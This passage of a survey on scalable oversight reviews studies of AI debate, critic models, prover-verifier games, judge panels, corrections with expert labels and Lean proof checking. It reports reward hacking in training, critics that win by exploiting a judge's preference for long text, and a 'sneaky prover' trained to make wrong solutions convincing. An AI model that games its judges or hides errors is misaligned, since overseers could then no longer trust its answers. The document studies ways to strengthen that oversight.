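*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with two alternatives on nine sets of two-option questions. In *consultancy*, a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. In direct answering, the judge answers the question alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

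Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Most judges were also more accurate with debate than when they answered directly, if the debaters could quote an article that the judge couldn't see. On text questions where everyone had the same information, debate helped GPT-3.5 somewhat, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate.

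*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a format closer to ordinary reviewing. A strong model proposes an answer, and a second copy of the model, acting as critic, says whether the answer is right and why. Both can then add to their arguments before the weaker judge gives a verdict. The baseline was consultancy, in which the model argued for its own answer without a critic.

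The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from coloured grids. The last column shows the critic's effect on macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to judging correct answers and judging incorrect ones.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems solved alone (proposer / judge) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
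| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +7.3 to +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 |

The first row has a range because the gain depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. The changes in the second and third rows could easily be due to chance.

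Where the critic helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers, the error weaker judges tend to make with strong systems. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while wrongful rejections stayed about the same. For example, the critic could name an input on which a program failed, and the judge could then check that case.

In the two pairings without a clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and in only 16% to 31% with one. Both problems occurred in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. A single critique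 worked as well as a longer exchange, so the aid needs fairly little extra computation.

Human judges may benefit more from debate than weaker AI models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same.

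The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but that of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The debates affected people and AI differently partly because most of the AI judges knew many of the answers beforehand. Even after the debate, people were wrong about two times in five, which is not much better than guessing.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate helped people and consultancy did not, this time with claims about COVID-19. In that study, however, AI judges with assigned personas were 78.5% accurate after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Debate can also reward style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks moved people's verdicts on detective stories by 8.6 points towards whichever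 side used them.

A critic used in training has to keep helping the judge as the policy learns what the judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics, with a policy that soon became more capable than the judge. One model learned to be both solver and critic. The judge read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

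Without a critic, the policy's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% with an answer key. The critic's effect on the peak was small, but the policy trained with it also stayed near its peak, so it mattered less exactly when training stopped.

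The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs, critiques grew longer, and the critic almost always won because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also prevented the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. Debate therefore stops helping when a critic can win more easily by exploiting the judge's biases than by finding real mistakes.

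### Training systems to write checkable solutions

A developer can also train the stronger system to write solutions that a weaker judge can follow. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research which found that larger models tend to produce work that is harder to criticise, so this training matters more as systems improve.

Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A small model, the verifier, first learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model then learns to play two roles. As the helpful prover, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as the sneaky prover, it earns rewards for wrong solutions that convince the verifier. The verifier trains again on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeats.

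Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although they had played no part in the training. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer.

People got worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same training can also teach a model to hide its mistakes. The verifier learns from known answers, which limits the method to problems that somebody can already mark, unless the clearer style carries over to other problems. Clear writing also can't help with a step that the judge wouldn't understand even with a perfect explanation.

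### Panels of different models

A panel can correct errors that only a minority of its members make. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, uses three judges from three developers. Each judge scores the essay against a reference solution, and the benchmark takes the median. If the scores were 3, 7 and 8 out of 10, the result would be 7, and the harsh judge would have little influence. But if two of the three judges were too generous, the median would be too high.

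The benchmark also has the judges score three controls for each case: the reference solution, the reference solution to another case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that gives the correct reference solution a middling mark, or the answer that only repeats the facts a good one, is misusing the scale. This is an easy way to detect compression, at least at the two ends of the scale.

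A panel of small models can sometimes judge better than a single large model. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which small judges from different model families matched human raters more closely than a single large judge did. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that panels improved judging by up to 15%. But that paper measured only whether a judge's preferences were consistent with one another, and a panel that always made the same mistake would be perfectly consistent.

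Carro and colleagues tested panels on the same scientific statements. When groups of people voted, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy.

The AI panels gained less. The researchers had instructed some of the judges to hold a false belief, so accuracy started near 50%. A majority vote of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 was right 53.8% of the time after the debate, which was not a clear improvement. Seven copies did not do significantly better than three. When Carro and colleagues made three copies reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

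Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed models from three companies, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In these mixed panels, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, while the reverse was true in single-model panels. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the variety of models may not fully explain the result.

Combining models in a panel helps little when they make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch added Jev, the classifier whose errors language models tended to repeat, to a panel of three language models, and this never significantly improved the results. A developer can check whether a panel is worth its cost by comparing its members' errors on a few questions with known answers.

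### Correcting scores with a few expert labels

Correcting a judge's average score requires its error rates, and a small expert-marked sample gives only an unreliable estimate of them.

Suppose a judge flags 30% of a system's answers as wrong. In the expert-marked sample, it caught 8 of the 10 wrong answers and also flagged 10% of the correct ones. The estimated share of wrong answers is then (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 29%. But with only 10 wrong answers in the sample, the judge's true catch rate could be 60% instead of 80%, which would raise the estimate to 40%.

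Shen and colleagues take their bounds on the judge's error rates from the expert-marked sample itself:

1. The developer counts how often the judge caught wrong answers and how often it flagged correct ones.
2. From these counts, a standard formula gives a range that has a 75% probability of containing each rate. For a judge that caught 8 out of 10 wrong answers, the range is about 60% to 88%. For one that caught 80 out of 100, it is about 75% to 84%.
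3. A program then finds the share of wrong answers and the two judge rates that best fit all the data, including the judge's verdicts on the unmarked answers, while keeping the judge's rates within their ranges.

The bounds keep the program from settling on an implausible error rate when there are few labels, which is when the method helped most. But each range has about a one in four chance of missing the true rate, and a miss would bias the result. Wider ranges would miss less often, but the estimate would vary more.

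Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence, which produced the largest gains, also divides an already small expert sample among several groups.

This kind of correction can reduce overrating or underrating of a whole system, but it can't show which individual verdicts were wrong. It therefore helps a developer rank systems much more than it helps one choose the best answer to a question. The expert-marked answers must also come from the system being measured. Dorner and colleagues proved that the saving in expert labels is limited when the judge is no more accurate than that system.

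### Formal proof checking

In mathematics, a program can take over part of the judging. With a proof checker such as Lean, someone writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already checked. The proof's length, style and difficulty don't affect the verdict, so a weak judge can rely on it even if the judge couldn't follow the argument.

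This almost eliminates the acceptance of invalid proofs, the error that weak AI judges made so often on olympiad solutions. Lean can still reject a correct proof if it was badly translated or if the translator left out a step that any mathematician would consider obvious, so a rejection doesn't establish that the original argument is wrong.

The judge still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. Contradictory conditions are worse, because Lean will then accept a proof of any conclusion. No number is both greater than 1 and less than 1, for instance, so a theorem restricted to such numbers can conclude anything about them.

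A theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so it is often far less work to check. But the statement may depend on many definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change its meaning. The judge should also look at the list of axioms the proof uses, which Lean can print, in case the author has assumed the hard part.

Formal checking is no help with work that nobody can state precisely enough to prove, which includes most essays, grant proposals and research plans.
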